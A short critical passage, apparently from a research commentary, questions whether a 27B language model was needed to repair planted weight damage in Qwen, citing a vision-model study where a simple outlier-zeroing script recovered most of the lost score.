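Fan and colleagues did not compare the 27B model with a script, although finding one enormous outlier is easy to automate. Li and colleagues had planted the same kind of damage in their vision models, and a script that set unusually large rows of weights to zero recovered 94% to 100% of the lost score. That result may not hold for language models, but until someone tests such a script on Qwen, it is unclear whether this repair needed a language model.
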